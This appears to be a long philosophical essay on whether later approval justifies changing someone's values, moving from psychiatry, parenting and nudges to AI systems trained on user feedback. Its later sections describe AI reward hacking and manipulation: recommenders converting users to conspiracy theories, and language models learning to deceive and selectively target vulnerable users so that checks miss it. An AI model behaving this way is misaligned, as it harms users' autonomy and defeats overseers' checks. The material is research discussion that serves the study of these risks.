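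The step from premise 3 to the conclusion is harder to defend. When doctors admit a patient, they do not know whether she will be among the 63% who later approve or the 37% who don't. If later approval is what makes compulsion permissible, doctors wronged more than a third of the European patients, and the other patients' approval does not justify compelling those who disapproved. Doctors might reply that patients who still disapprove have not recovered. This is probably true of some of them, but if doctors dismiss all disapproval on this ground, patients' later views can no longer show whether compulsion was justified. The justification then depends on premise 1, that the patient could not judge properly when she refused.

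The theory is most convincing when a patient later judges her treatment by values she held before she fell ill. Suppose a careful woman gives away her savings during a manic episode, and doctors treat her against her will. When she thanks them a month later, she is saying what she would have said before the episode. The doctors could have appealed to those earlier values without predicting her gratitude, perhaps by asking her family what she had always cared about. But if the treatment had given her values she had never held, her thanks would be more like those of the vampire's neighbour.

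### Approval that the intervention produced

Parents also act against the wishes of people who may thank them later. *Transforming Others* (Howard 2015) discusses the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, who described parental paternalism as a wager that children will one day see the wisdom of the restrictions on them. Dworkin called this later approval "future-oriented consent" and introduced it as a limit on what parents may do. Under such a limit, parents may not impose anything their child could never come to welcome. The permission claim, that they may impose whatever their child will welcome, is much stronger.

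John Rawls gave an example that counts against the stronger claim. A psychiatrist is considering a treatment, such as shock therapy, that will make a patient abandon her philosophical beliefs. Afterwards she will sincerely endorse both her new beliefs and the treatment. Rawls thought her later endorsement irrelevant to whether the psychiatrist may go ahead. Howard explains why it seems circular to defend the treatment this way. The psychiatrist says the treatment is permissible because the patient will be glad of it, but he can explain her gladness only by saying that he will have treated her. That explanation identifies the cause of her approval but gives her no reason to approve.

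Howard nevertheless thinks that Rawls dismisses later approval too quickly. A person's values always have causes, such as her upbringing, her friendships and the body she was born with. If the patient develops her new outlook over time and can give independent reasons for it, it is not obvious why her approval should count for nothing just because a treatment started the process. Parents also change their children's interests and values without asking them, for example through piano lessons, and hardly anyone objects to the lessons for that reason.

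But Rawls's patient differs from a child in another way. A small child has few settled values, and somebody has to bring her up, so adults will shape what she cares about whatever they do. The patient already has convictions, and the psychiatrist could leave them alone. His defence has to explain why he may replace them, and her later reasons, however good, don't explain that. Howard deliberately sets authority aside by writing about parents, who normally have it. Howard's conclusions therefore help people who are already entitled to decide for someone, but they can't create that entitlement.

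### Consulting every possible future

The writer A. J. Liebling told a story about an old clown from the Fratellini family who explained on French television why good young clowns were so scarce. When he was a child, the clown said, his father had broken his legs so that he would walk comically, and he blessed his father for it. Howard imagines the father reasoning that his son will be glad one day, just as he is glad that his own father did the same to him. The father's prediction may well be correct, but he obviously should not break his son's legs.

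Howard argues that the father wrongly considers only one future. He should also ask how his son would feel about growing up with healthy legs. The son would be glad of that too, so the father should then ask how reliable each attitude would be. Breaking the boy's legs takes away most other careers, so the son's gladness about the injury might be an adaptive preference. The father can see this possibility even if he thinks clowning is the best profession. The son's gladness at having healthy legs would raise no such suspicion, so the father should leave the boy's legs alone.

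For decisions on someone else's behalf, Howard adopts a version of the principle that Harman was unsure about, which combines reasonable gladness if one acts with reasonable regret if one does not. The table applies this comparison to three of her examples and an invented case of teaching a child to read.

| Decision | If the parent does it | If the parent doesn't | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching a child to read | Glad, reasonably | Regrets it, reasonably | Permissible |
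| Breaking the boy's legs | Glad, but perhaps only through adapting | Glad, reasonably | Leave them alone |
| A cochlear implant for a deaf baby | Glad, reasonably | Glad, reasonably | No answer |
| Sending the bored boy Milo to school | Wishes he had stayed at home | Wishes he had gone | No answer |

Milo, the hero of the children's book *The Phantom Tollbooth*, longs to be out of school when he is in it and in school when he is out. In the last two rows, parents have to decide on other grounds, such as whether school is good for Milo. Howard doubts Harman's assumption that deafness is worse than hearing, so she rejects the Deafness Argument without concluding that the parents should choose the implant. She also counts attitudes that grow out of a transformative experience, although Harman thinks they usually cannot show what is best. A parent can justify a choice as permissible without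 showing that it is best. Parents have careers and other obligations, and a deaf single mother may reasonably raise her son in sign language without an implant, even if she thinks an implant would benefit him most.

The verdict on the clown depends on a judgement about his options. Howard thinks Stevie's mother can reasonably deny that deafness significantly reduces her son's options, though it makes some goals harder to reach. Harman would disagree, and comparing futures cannot settle their dispute. A father who sends his son to a strict religious school might also deny that he is narrowing the boy's options, or say that the options he is closing off are not worth having.

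The same comparison applies to the "thank you" theory. If doctors treat the woman with mania, she will probably be glad. If they don't, she may stay ill, go on giving money away and be glad that nobody stopped her. Since she would then be glad either way, her gladness after treatment can justify treating her only if the doctors show that her gladness while ill is unreasonable. That would also show that her refusal is unreasonable, which is most of their case and doesn't depend on her gratitude. If she would recover without treatment, the comparison may favour leaving her alone, since she might then be glad that nobody had forced her.

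### Stopping or imposing a transformation

Adults who can judge for themselves raise a different question, because nobody has been appointed to decide for them. In *Transformative experience and the right to revelatory autonomy*, Akhlaghi (2022) asks when one person may try to prevent another from making a transformative choice. In one example, Adam is thinking of becoming a parent and his brother Charlie considers trying to stop him. Akhlaghi objects to justifying interference on the ground that parenthood would be bad for Adam, because Charlie cannot know this. Even if Charlie has children, he knows only what it was like for him, and Adam might react differently. It is also unclear whether Charlie should consider what Adam wants now or what he would want as a father.

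Akhlaghi concludes that Adam has a right to revelatory autonomy, which is a right to decide for himself whether to discover who he will become. Other people therefore have a duty not to interfere. The right belongs to the present Adam, so Charlie does not have to work out what a later Adam would think. It rests on the value of self-authorship, which means having some part in making oneself who one is. The right can be outweighed, so others have no duty to stand back when a man wants to discover what a killing spree would make of him, because of what he would do to his victims. It also grows stronger as a choice becomes more likely to change someone's core values, so interfering with a friend's decision to go to university needs a better reason than talking her out of her first cheeseburger.

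He thinks rational persuasion can count as interference. Without insulting Adam's intelligence, Charlie can still press his arguments so early or so hard that Adam never gets to think for himself, or speak as though he knew what parenthood would be like for Adam. This seems right about some conversations, but surely a brother does nothing wrong by saying once that he is worried about money.

Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald (2025), in *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?*, accept that people interfere in these choices with less justification than they suppose, but deny that a special right explains this. They argue that such a right would fail to cover many transformative choices and would cover many that are unlikely to transform anyone. They also think Akhlaghi's account faces the same problem of knowledge as the views he rejects. In his other example of permissible interference, he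 says that friends may stop someone from cutting off the lower half of his body to find out what that would be like, because they have strong reasons to protect him from gratuitous harm. But they can appeal to harm only if they can tell that the result would be bad for him without knowing what it would be like. If they can tell in this case, Charlie may sometimes be able to tell too.

A right to undergo a change does not protect someone who wants to stay as she is. In *Don't Tell Me to Change*, Silver (2026) adds a right to decline transformative experiences, which he also grounds in self-authorship. In one of his examples, Samuel, who is seventeen, has earned enough credits to start university a year early but could stay at school and finish with his classmates. Silver thinks Samuel's parents would wrong him by forcing him to go early, even if university would make him happier. On this view,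 the vampire's neighbour can object to having been bitten even though she now enjoys being a vampire.

Silver's right protects what a person has made of herself through her own earlier decisions, so it gives little protection to small children, who have made few. It may also permit some compulsory psychiatric treatment. If an illness has suddenly replaced a woman's values, doctors who treat her against her will may be protecting the life she had made. This defence is weaker if she has lived with her condition for twenty years and built her friendships and work around it.

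### Nudges and the self who judges them

A nudge changes how a choice is set up, making one option more likely while leaving the others open. For example, an employer might enrol all staff in a pension plan and let them opt out. Thaler and Sunstein's test, that nudges should leave people better off "as judged by themselves", works well when a nudge serves a wish that someone already has. A patient who wants to take her pills but keeps forgetting will judge a reminder by the same standard before and after receiving it.

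The test gives a less useful answer when the nudge affects what people prefer. Collins (2018), in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes an example of Sunstein's in which an employer automatically enrols Mary in a cheap "Bronze" health plan, and she prefers it to the more generous ones. In a parallel world, the default is a more generous plan and she prefers that, so she approves of whichever default the employer chooses. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, find the same problem in life-changing choices, where people might be happy either way, so the test does not pick out one option.

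In a 2023 paper, Richard Pettigrew objects that a transformative nudge can create the later self who approves of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he therefore amends the test to use aggregate utility, his weighted sum of what a person's earlier and later selves want. Suppose a government automatically enrols school-leavers in a year of military service, and most of them don't bother to opt out. One of them has the following invented utilities.

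| | Serves | Doesn't serve |
|---|---|---|
| Self before the nudge | 3 | 7 |
| Later self who leads that life | 10 | 8 |

A woman who was nudged into joining the army is delighted with it after a year, so the nudge passes Thaler and Sunstein's test. Suppose her earlier self rates service 3 and civilian life 7, while her later self rates them 10 and 8. If each self has a weight of 1/2, service scores (3 + 10)/2 = 6.5 and civilian life scores (7 + 8)/2 = 7.5, so the nudge fails a test that compares these scores. Service scores higher only if her earlier self has a weight below 1/3.

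This is an improvement, because the government can no longer justify the nudge just by producing a satisfied soldier. But it still has to choose the weights. Pettigrew thinks that people can reasonably weight their selves in many different ways, so the nudge might be justified for one school-leaver but not for another with the same utilities. A government that nudged everyone at once would have to guess their weights, and one that wanted more soldiers would be tempted to give the later self most of the weight. It could avoid the problem by setting no default and asking everyone to choose, though this costs more and some people would rather not decide.

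Large-scale nudging also complicates Akhlaghi's claim that nobody can know in advance how a transformation will go. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nudges work only if their effects are somewhat predictable. A government might know that about 80% of recruits end up valuing discipline more, although no recruit knows what that will be like for her. It would then understand the likely change better than the recruits do, so it would have reason to tell them about it before they serve.

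### An earlier self who binds a later one

Sometimes the conflict is reversed, and a person's earlier decision controls what others may do to her later. In an advance directive, a person states how doctors should treat her if she can no longer decide. In his 1993 book *Life's Dominion*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. She seemed extremely happy, painting the same picture repeatedly and reading mystery novels although her place in the book jumped around from day to day. Dworkin asked what doctors should do if Margo had signed a directive while she was well, refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness she got after developing dementia. Suppose she now catches pneumonia, which antibiotics would easily cure.

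Dworkin thought the doctors should follow the directive. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich or a piece of music, from critical interests, which concern what makes a person's life as a whole good. On his view, Margo can still enjoy things but can no longer form an opinion about her life as a whole, so respecting her autonomy means acting on the opinion she formed before.

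The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disagreed with Dworkin, arguing that people who sign directives often know little about dementia and can't revise their instructions once they learn what it is like for them. She also doubted that most people care as much as he supposed about how their lives fit together as a whole. Her main concern was the woman as she is now, who enjoys her life and would lose it for the sake of a plan that no longer means anything to her.

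Margo may be unable to compare her life with the alternative, so her contentment is not endorsement. This helps Dworkin, since no later judgement competes with the directive. It does not fully answer Dresser, who argues that a person's pleasure can matter even if she has no opinion about it. Dworkin's argument is also weaker for people in earlier stages of dementia. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argues that many of them can still value things, for example by thinking it would be wrong to let a friend down, even if they need help to act on those values. If such a patient now says she wants to live, she is making a later judgement, and doctors cannot ignore it on the grounds that she has none.

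The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a more radical possibility. If dementia has changed someone so much that she is a different person, following her directive is like binding her to a stranger's wishes. That view would undermine most directives, and it would also imply that Margo's children are no longer her children. Parfit's weaker idea, that a self has less authority over another self to which it is only slightly connected, is enough to support some of Dresser's caution. Comfort might then override a directive that refuses antibiotics, while a directive about where to be buried could stand, since following it wouldn't make Margo worse off.

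Agreements to accept psychiatric treatment raise an easier version of the problem. Suppose Nadia has bipolar disorder and has had four manic episodes. While she is well, she signs a statement asking her doctors to admit her if she stops sleeping and starts giving money away, even if she protests. People call this a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast. Unlike Margo, Nadia knows from experience what she is agreeing to, and she can cancel the agreement when she recovers. If she renews it after each episode, her doctors have both her prior consent and her later approval.

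The agreement should not bind Nadia when she is well. If she decides, after sleeping normally for months, that she would rather risk another episode than go back to hospital, she has changed her mind. Holding her to the agreement would treat her as the Russian nobleman wanted his wife to treat him, and his younger self had no better claim to judge than his older self. Her doctors therefore need to tell illness from a change of values. The signs she listed in advance are useful because she chose them herself, but they can still mislead, since a person may stop sleeping because she has fallen in love.

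### What earlier consent supplies

A surgeon who asks for consent beforehand gives the patient a chance to refuse and prevent the operation. If he relies on her later approval instead, he has already operated by the time she can answer, and if she does not approve, he can only apologise. Dworkin's word "wager" is accurate, but the patient bears most of the loss if the surgeon's bet fails.

Consent also changes what other people are entitled to do. Suppose a man borrows his neighbour's car without asking, and she tells him afterwards that she doesn't mind. She has forgiven him or dropped her complaint, but he still took the car without permission. Some philosophers think that consent can come later, and Howard cites Eric Chwang's defence of this view and Douglas Husak's doubts about it. Even if it can, her later consent could not have guided the man when he took the car. He had only a prediction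 that she wouldn't mind, and he would have had the same prediction if she had turned out to be furious.

Consent given before an intervention cannot have been shaped by it. This matters most for transformations, because the more an intervention changes someone, the less we can infer from her later approval about whether she would have allowed it. A person who consents beforehand can also set terms. Nadia might agree to medication but refuse shock therapy, while a grateful patient approves of all the treatment, or the parts she liked, only once it is over.

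A patient's consent to a transformation will often be poorly informed, for the reasons Paul gives, so it is weak evidence that the change will be good for her. Her later approval might even be better evidence. But her consent can still give the doctor permission, much as someone can agree to go with a friend without knowing the destination.

Prior consent is not enough either. A cult recruiter can invite a student to a dinner, then a weekend, then a year, and get her permission each time. By the time she agrees to the year, the dinner and the weekend have already changed what she wants, so her consent is partly a product of his influence. To rely on it, he would need to have told her at the dinner where the steps were leading, while she could still judge the plan by the values she brought with her.

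## AI systems that optimise for the approval of people they influence

The cult recruiter asks for each new permission from a student he has already influenced. An AI assistant that learns from its user's approval can end up in the same position without anyone planning it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to disregard this and order fast food. Like the Russian nobleman's wife, the assistant has to go against either the earlier request or the later one.

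In a second version of the story, developers have trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and during training it scored higher by soothing her health worries than by urging her to eat well. So it soothes her, and she comes to eat badly without guilt. She is truly satisfied and endorses what the assistant did, although the outcome might have horrified her at the start. Anyone who judges the assistant by her final approval will count it as a success.

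### A model in which the judge can change

In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward, a numerical score. The usual mathematical model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of the possible states of the world, the actions available, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores every step. The system looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward. The reward function represents what people want, and it never changes.

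The Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP, of Carroll and colleagues adds the person's cognitive state, θ. This covers anything that affects how she scores events, including her values, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, and an action can change the person as well as the world. The model therefore has to specify

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

the probability that action *a* turns world *s* into *s′* and also turns the person from θ into θ′.

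Two versions of the same person can score the same step differently. If no policy is best according to every version she could become, the model is "normatively ambiguous". Treating her current version, θ, as just another fact about the world doesn't remove the ambiguity, because the designers still have to choose which version's scores to use at each step.

Since θ includes beliefs, the model does not distinguish a woman who learns that her city is safe from one who stops caring about safety. Carroll and colleagues agree that it seems strange to call the first a change in her reward function, but they reply that current methods of learning what people want pick up beliefs, moods and biases along with values, and that nobody has a reliable way to separate them.

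### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one, and doing nothing returns him to his original views. The two versions of Bob score each step as follows.

| | System shows conspiracy theories | System does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | −100 | 10 |
| Altered Bob | 100 | −100 |

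Suppose that Bob scores each step by the views he holds at that moment. If the system shows him conspiracy theories at every one of *H* steps, the original Bob scores the first at −100 and the altered Bob scores the other *H* − 1 at 100 each. The total is

−100 + 100(*H* − 1) = 100(*H* − 2).

Doing nothing earns 10*H* over *H* steps. Over two steps, doing nothing earns 20 and influencing Bob earns 0. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 30 and influencing him earns 100, so the best policy is to convert him, and its advantage grows with every further step.

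Carroll and colleagues point out that even correct scores show conversion is better for Bob only if we can add up scores over time and compare the scales of two selves, which is the problem Pettigrew faced with the parent. Letting Bob score conversion lower if he hates the idea more would also let him score strategically. If the original Bob changed his −100 to −10,000 to protect himself, the altered Bob could raise his own scores in reply, and neither would have a reason to stop.

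Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result. Suppose a person has two possible sets of values and the system can move her irreversibly from one to the other. If she would then be more satisfied per step, on average, than she could have been before, and the system plans far enough ahead, the best policy is to change her. The loss from the change occurs once, while the gain recurs. If changing her loses 1,000 points but makes every later step one point better, the gains make up for the loss after 1,000 steps. This is Pettigrew's Stoic objection again, except that the system, rather than the person, now gains by making her easier to satisfy.

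A system that plans only a short way ahead isn't necessarily safer, because some kinds of influence bring immediate rewards. A recommender can please a reader with a misleading headline, and the reader becomes disillusioned with its recommendations only later. A longer plan is better in this case, and avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer plans. In another constructed case, influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps and then gains 9, 8, 7 and so on, while leaving the person alone gains one point a step. Influence scores higher only for plans of six to fifteen steps. A designer can't choose a safe planning length without knowing which kinds of influence are possible.

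### Judging by the values a person starts with

The obvious remedy, scoring every step by Bob's initial views, works only if he is not yet a conspiracy theorist when the developers record them. In that case, showing him conspiracy theories loses 100 points each time, so the system leaves him alone. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, showing them gains 100 points a step and doing nothing loses 100, so the system keeps showing them. If he then returned to the views he held before, the best policy would be to convert him again, although he would by then object.

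Carroll and colleagues use "reward lock-in" for a system holding a person to the values he had when they were first measured. Measuring them again every few months may not help, because if the system has kept him believing in conspiracy theories in the meantime, he will ask for more of the same. A therapy chatbot that learned a user's preferences while he endorsed an unhealthy way of thinking could do similar harm by continuing to encourage it when he would otherwise have come to question it.

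They also imagine a cooperative cooking game in which a robot helps a human player, who comes to enjoy whichever task he does. At first he cares only about delivering finished dishes. A robot that maximises his initial preferences has an incentive to stop him from putting an onion in a pot, because he might start to like it and deliver fewer dishes. A robot that maximises his preferences at each moment has an incentive to block his way to the plates until he takes up onions, because each dish needs three onions and only one plate, so a player who likes onions has more chances to enjoy himself. Neither incentive depends on whether coming to like onions would be good for him.

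Judging by a person's initial values can even push them away from those values. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if poetry won't make him happy. He does nothing about it, though his AI assistant could motivate him. If he did become a poet, he would dislike the life. An assistant that serves his initial ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, although he then scores every step at −10. One that goes by his feelings at each moment will leave him alone. This second rule spares Derek a miserable life but converts Bob, whom the first rule protects.

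### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might give a system. The table lists the best policy under each one for Derek and for Bob, assuming Bob starts with his original views and the system plans at least three steps ahead.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
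| Final reward | The person at the end | Converts him | Pushes him into poetry until the last step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | The person he would have been at each step without the system | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the system may not alter how his values develop | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
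| Myopic reward | The person at each step, with no regard for later steps | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designers choose | Depends on the version | Depends on the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version he could become | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

Final reward relies on a person's retrospective judgment, which is often better, but it ignores the judgments of their earlier selves. It therefore encourages influence even more readily than real-time reward does. The system would convert Bob even if it had only one step, because the altered Bob would give that step 100, while an unaltered Bob would give inaction 10. The policy that maximises Derek's final reward is to encourage him until the last step and then stop. Stopping presumably lets his old ambition return, so when he gives his final verdict he admires poets and approves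 of the years he spent disliking poetry.

The natural shifts reward evaluates each moment by what the person would have wanted then if the system had not existed. This lets Bob change his mind in his own way, so it avoids the simplest kind of lock-in. However, people's values do not always develop well by themselves, and this objective does not include helping anyone do better. It also does not protect Derek, who would have kept wanting to be a poet.

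Constrained real-time reward forbids the system from changing how a person's values develop. This rules out unwanted influence, but also most useful influence. In most of the examples, the only policy it allows is to do nothing. A therapy chatbot could hardly operate under it, because people use one to help them change.

A myopic system, which maximises only immediate reward, protects the original Bob because showing him conspiracy theories loses 100 points now and later gains don't count. It doesn't protect the altered Bob, who asks for conspiracy theories and gets them. It also recommends clickbait, and because it can't plan ahead, it is less useful for everything else.

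With privileged reward, the designers decide which version of the person judges correctly, such as the one who would be best informed. This is fine if they choose well, but the objective doesn't tell them how to choose, which is the hard part of the problem. If they chose the ambitious Derek, the system would still drive him into a life he dislikes. A weighted sum of selves like Pettigrew's would also need someone to set the weights.

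Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, which requires every possible version of the person to score a policy at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that can't be improved for any version without making it worse for another. This permits influence that all the versions welcome. For Bob, only inaction passes, because the original Bob scores every conspiracy theory far below being left alone. Carroll and colleagues say that if a system can't take any action that passes, designers should perhaps reconsider whether to build it.

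ParetoUD lets every possible version of a person veto the system's actions, including versions that only the system could produce, even if it never produces them. An assistant might have to stop reminding Alice about her diet because she would find the reminders annoying if it had soothed her into not caring.

ParetoUD can also permit too much. In an example from the paper's appendix that Carroll and colleagues call implausible, a man drinks one unit of water a day, wants to drink two, and always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The system can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and drinks two. ParetoUD recommends this because every version of him would rather he drank two units than one. Yet he goes from being mildly dissatisfied, at −1 a day, to being anxious and dissatisfied, at −5. The anxious version would be just as anxious if he drank less, so its anxiety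 doesn't count against the policy. The fault seems to come from the model, in which, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge, people can't directly score a change from one set of values to another. The man therefore has no way to say that he would rather not become anxious.

Natural shifts reward, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD all compare the system with one that does nothing. For a news feed, it isn't clear what doing nothing would mean, since the feed has to show something. In the clickbait example, the default is the news that would appear on a site where readers' votes rank the stories, and the authors admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. If the default were clickbait, a feed that switched to serious news would count as influencing its readers.

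### The same numbers for welcome and unwelcome change

Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. When tired, she scores being nudged at −100 and being left alone at 10. After exercising, she feels energised and scores being nudged at 100 and being left alone at −100. She then thinks the trainer should nudge her even when she is tired. If the trainer leaves her alone, she becomes tired again.

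These scores are the same as Bob's, and the actions have the same effects. Many people would nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but no formula that uses only the numbers can recommend both. Carroll and colleagues conclude that even if there is a right answer in each case, the mathematical structure may not be enough to find it. They leave open whether nudging Diana is right, since it might be paternalistic and she may be entitled to her rest.

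A critic could say this only shows that the model is incomplete. Diana's trainer gets her to exercise, and she can compare that with how she felt on the sofa. Bob's feed gives him false beliefs, and he might not endorse his new views if he knew how he had acquired them. A model that recorded how each change came about could treat the two differently. Carroll and colleagues answer that a system can't realistically learn everything relevant from people's ratings, because it would have to represent the history of each change as well as its result. Someone would also have to decide which histories are acceptable, and the tests of reasons, control and disclosure gave no simple rule for that.

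### Training on people's ratings

Carroll and colleagues argue that developers already use some of these objectives without choosing them. Recommender systems that learn from clicks resemble real-time reward, because each click comes from the user as she is at that moment. Learning a person's preferences once and then training a system on them can resemble initial reward. Developers usually train chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and training favours the kind they prefer. This resembles final reward, because people judge after reading an answer that may have flattered them or sounded more authoritative than it should. The comparison depends on simplifying assumptions. Many of these judges are paid strangers, and an answer is more likely to mislead them about a fact than to change what they value.

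Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on ratings from simulated users. In their set-ups, the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get good ratings. When only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to target them and behaved appropriately with everyone else, so a check on a few ordinary conversations could easily miss the problem. Because the users were simulated, the experiment doesn't show how far such models would change real people's values.

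One remedy is to ask people for their ratings later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) note in *RLHS* that the value of much advice depends on its consequences. Someone who rates a shopping chatbot at the end of a conversation has to guess whether she will like what she buys, and the chatbot can influence her guess. Their method is called Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation. A model simulates the customer's decision and what happens next, and the evaluator sees this before giving a rating. The simulated outcome does not depend on what the chatbot claimed about the product, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating.

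Liang and colleagues trained some chatbots in the ordinary way and others on hindsight ratings, using another language model in place of human evaluators. As ordinary training went on, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose while the value they got from their purchases fell. In one example, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution, which none of the models on offer had. The chatbot trained in the ordinary way said that two of them had it, while the one trained on hindsight ratings correctly said that none did.

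They then tested the chatbots on 200 people, who each had to find a product that met a requirement. People scored −1 if they bought a product that failed the requirement and 0 if they bought nothing. If they bought a suitable product, their score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price they paid, so someone who paid $500 when $400 would have been enough scored 0.8.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
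|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from choices to keep or return the product | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People liked the two chatbots about equally until they learned what they had bought. This is strong evidence that immediate approval can reward bad advice, and that showing evaluators the consequences can correct this. But participants were assigned needs that the chatbots could not change, and the method's mathematics also assumes that a person's preferences stay the same.

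When a system can change a person's preferences, judging it in hindsight can make things worse. If developers wait until Bob has lived as a conspiracy theorist and then ask him, he will give the feed 100 points a step, which is its score under the final reward objective. If they instead simulate his future and show it to him now, he will judge it by his original values and with better information. But if the system has already altered Bob, he will judge the simulation by his altered values, and the system will lock those values in. Developers would therefore still have to choose whether to show the outcome to the earlier or the later self.

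Alice might be somewhere in between. If her diet leads to heart trouble and she wishes she had kept to her plan, asking her later will expose the assistant's mistake. If the assistant has taught her not to care much about her health, she may look back on the same heart trouble and say that the food was worth it.

### Limits, roles and personal assistants

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) proposes deliberately influencing evaluators so that their preferences fit the assumptions of the training method. The paper assumes that the task has a correct scoring rule, which developers can use to check whether the influence helped. This makes the proposal easier to defend, but nobody has such a rule for choosing between the two versions of Bob.

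*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for fitting systems to individuals but warns of what it calls preference laundering. Over a long period, a system could shift its user's preferences towards whatever is commercially or politically valuable, then serve them as though they had always been hers. A company could do this and still truthfully say that its assistant gives customers exactly what they ask for.

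Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build on DR-MDPs and accept that AI systems will inevitably influence preferences. They want designers to control how preferences change over time, with limits on how far and how fast a system may move preferences from a baseline. A limit on speed alone would still allow large changes over ten years of daily use. Their limits on total change would prevent that, but they could also restrict a trainer who was helping someone like Diana.

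Kanwal and Tran's distinction between layers of preference may be more useful here. The layers are passing wants, practical goals, commitments about who one is, and general values. Diana's wish to stay on the sofa might be only a passing want, and the nudge might serve one of her lasting goals. Bob's objection to conspiracy theories may belong to his settled view of himself. That difference would justify treating them differently even though their scores are the same. The distinction won't settle every case, since the man who feared becoming boring objected at the deepest layer and his later approval may have been just as deep. Kanwal and Tran also want people to endorse the changes on reflection, which again requires a choice between the earlier and the later self.

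A different response is to stop optimising for anyone's preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that an AI system should meet standards appropriate to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate and agree on these standards. Professionals already work like this to some extent. A doctor shouldn't falsely reassure a patient, even if the patient would thank her for it.

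Such a standard could forbid Alice's assistant from soothing well-founded worries, whatever she would later say about it. It would give less guidance in a case like Derek's, because a good assistant might reasonably either encourage his ambition or leave him in peace. The people who agree on the standards may also change their minds about them after years of using the systems. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously hopeful, because people often find mutually acceptable ways to help friends whose wishes are changing, without any theory of which wishes should count.

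## Evidence that AI systems shift values, and tests for acceptable influence

Bob and Alice are invented, so their cases cannot show how easily real AI systems change what people care about. Most of the evidence on that question concerns beliefs and attitudes, which are narrower than values. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes values as deeper guiding principles that shape a person's judgements across many situations. Beliefs and attitudes can change while values stay the same. For example, a woman who has always wanted to help poor tenants may come to support rent control because a chatbot tells her that it helps them.

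### The effect of one conversation

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI system or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was an AI system or a human. A control group chatted with an AI system about a neutral topic. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The AI systems changed people's ratings more than any group of humans did.

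Most of this effect faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, and 2,782 of them rated the same proposals 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points immediately after the conversations to 1.9 points, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers had not registered the follow-up in advance.

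The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI system gave about 15 pence more, on average, than those who had talked to a professional canvasser. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered participants a new £1 and detected no effect from either kind of conversation.

The AI systems seem to have persuaded people mainly by giving them more information, making about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI system to human message length and typing speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up. This matters for the idea that a change is acceptable if it comes about through reasons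 a person can weigh, because weighing the many reasons they received did not lead participants to filter out the false ones.

An older result looked more durable. In a 2024 experiment by Costello and colleagues, short AI dialogues reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months, as reported in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026). In 2026 Costello and colleagues reported that language models can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. Both results concern beliefs, not values, and a man who stops believing in a particular plot may distrust the government as much as ever.

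All these experiments tested one conversation or a few, whereas many people talk to an assistant every day. If each conversation on a topic left a lasting shift of 1.9 points, ten of them would add up to 19 points, more than the 13-point immediate effect of one. But if each conversation only renewed a temporary effect, the shift might never go far beyond 13 points and would fade once the conversations stopped. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open which is closer to the truth.

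### Months of use

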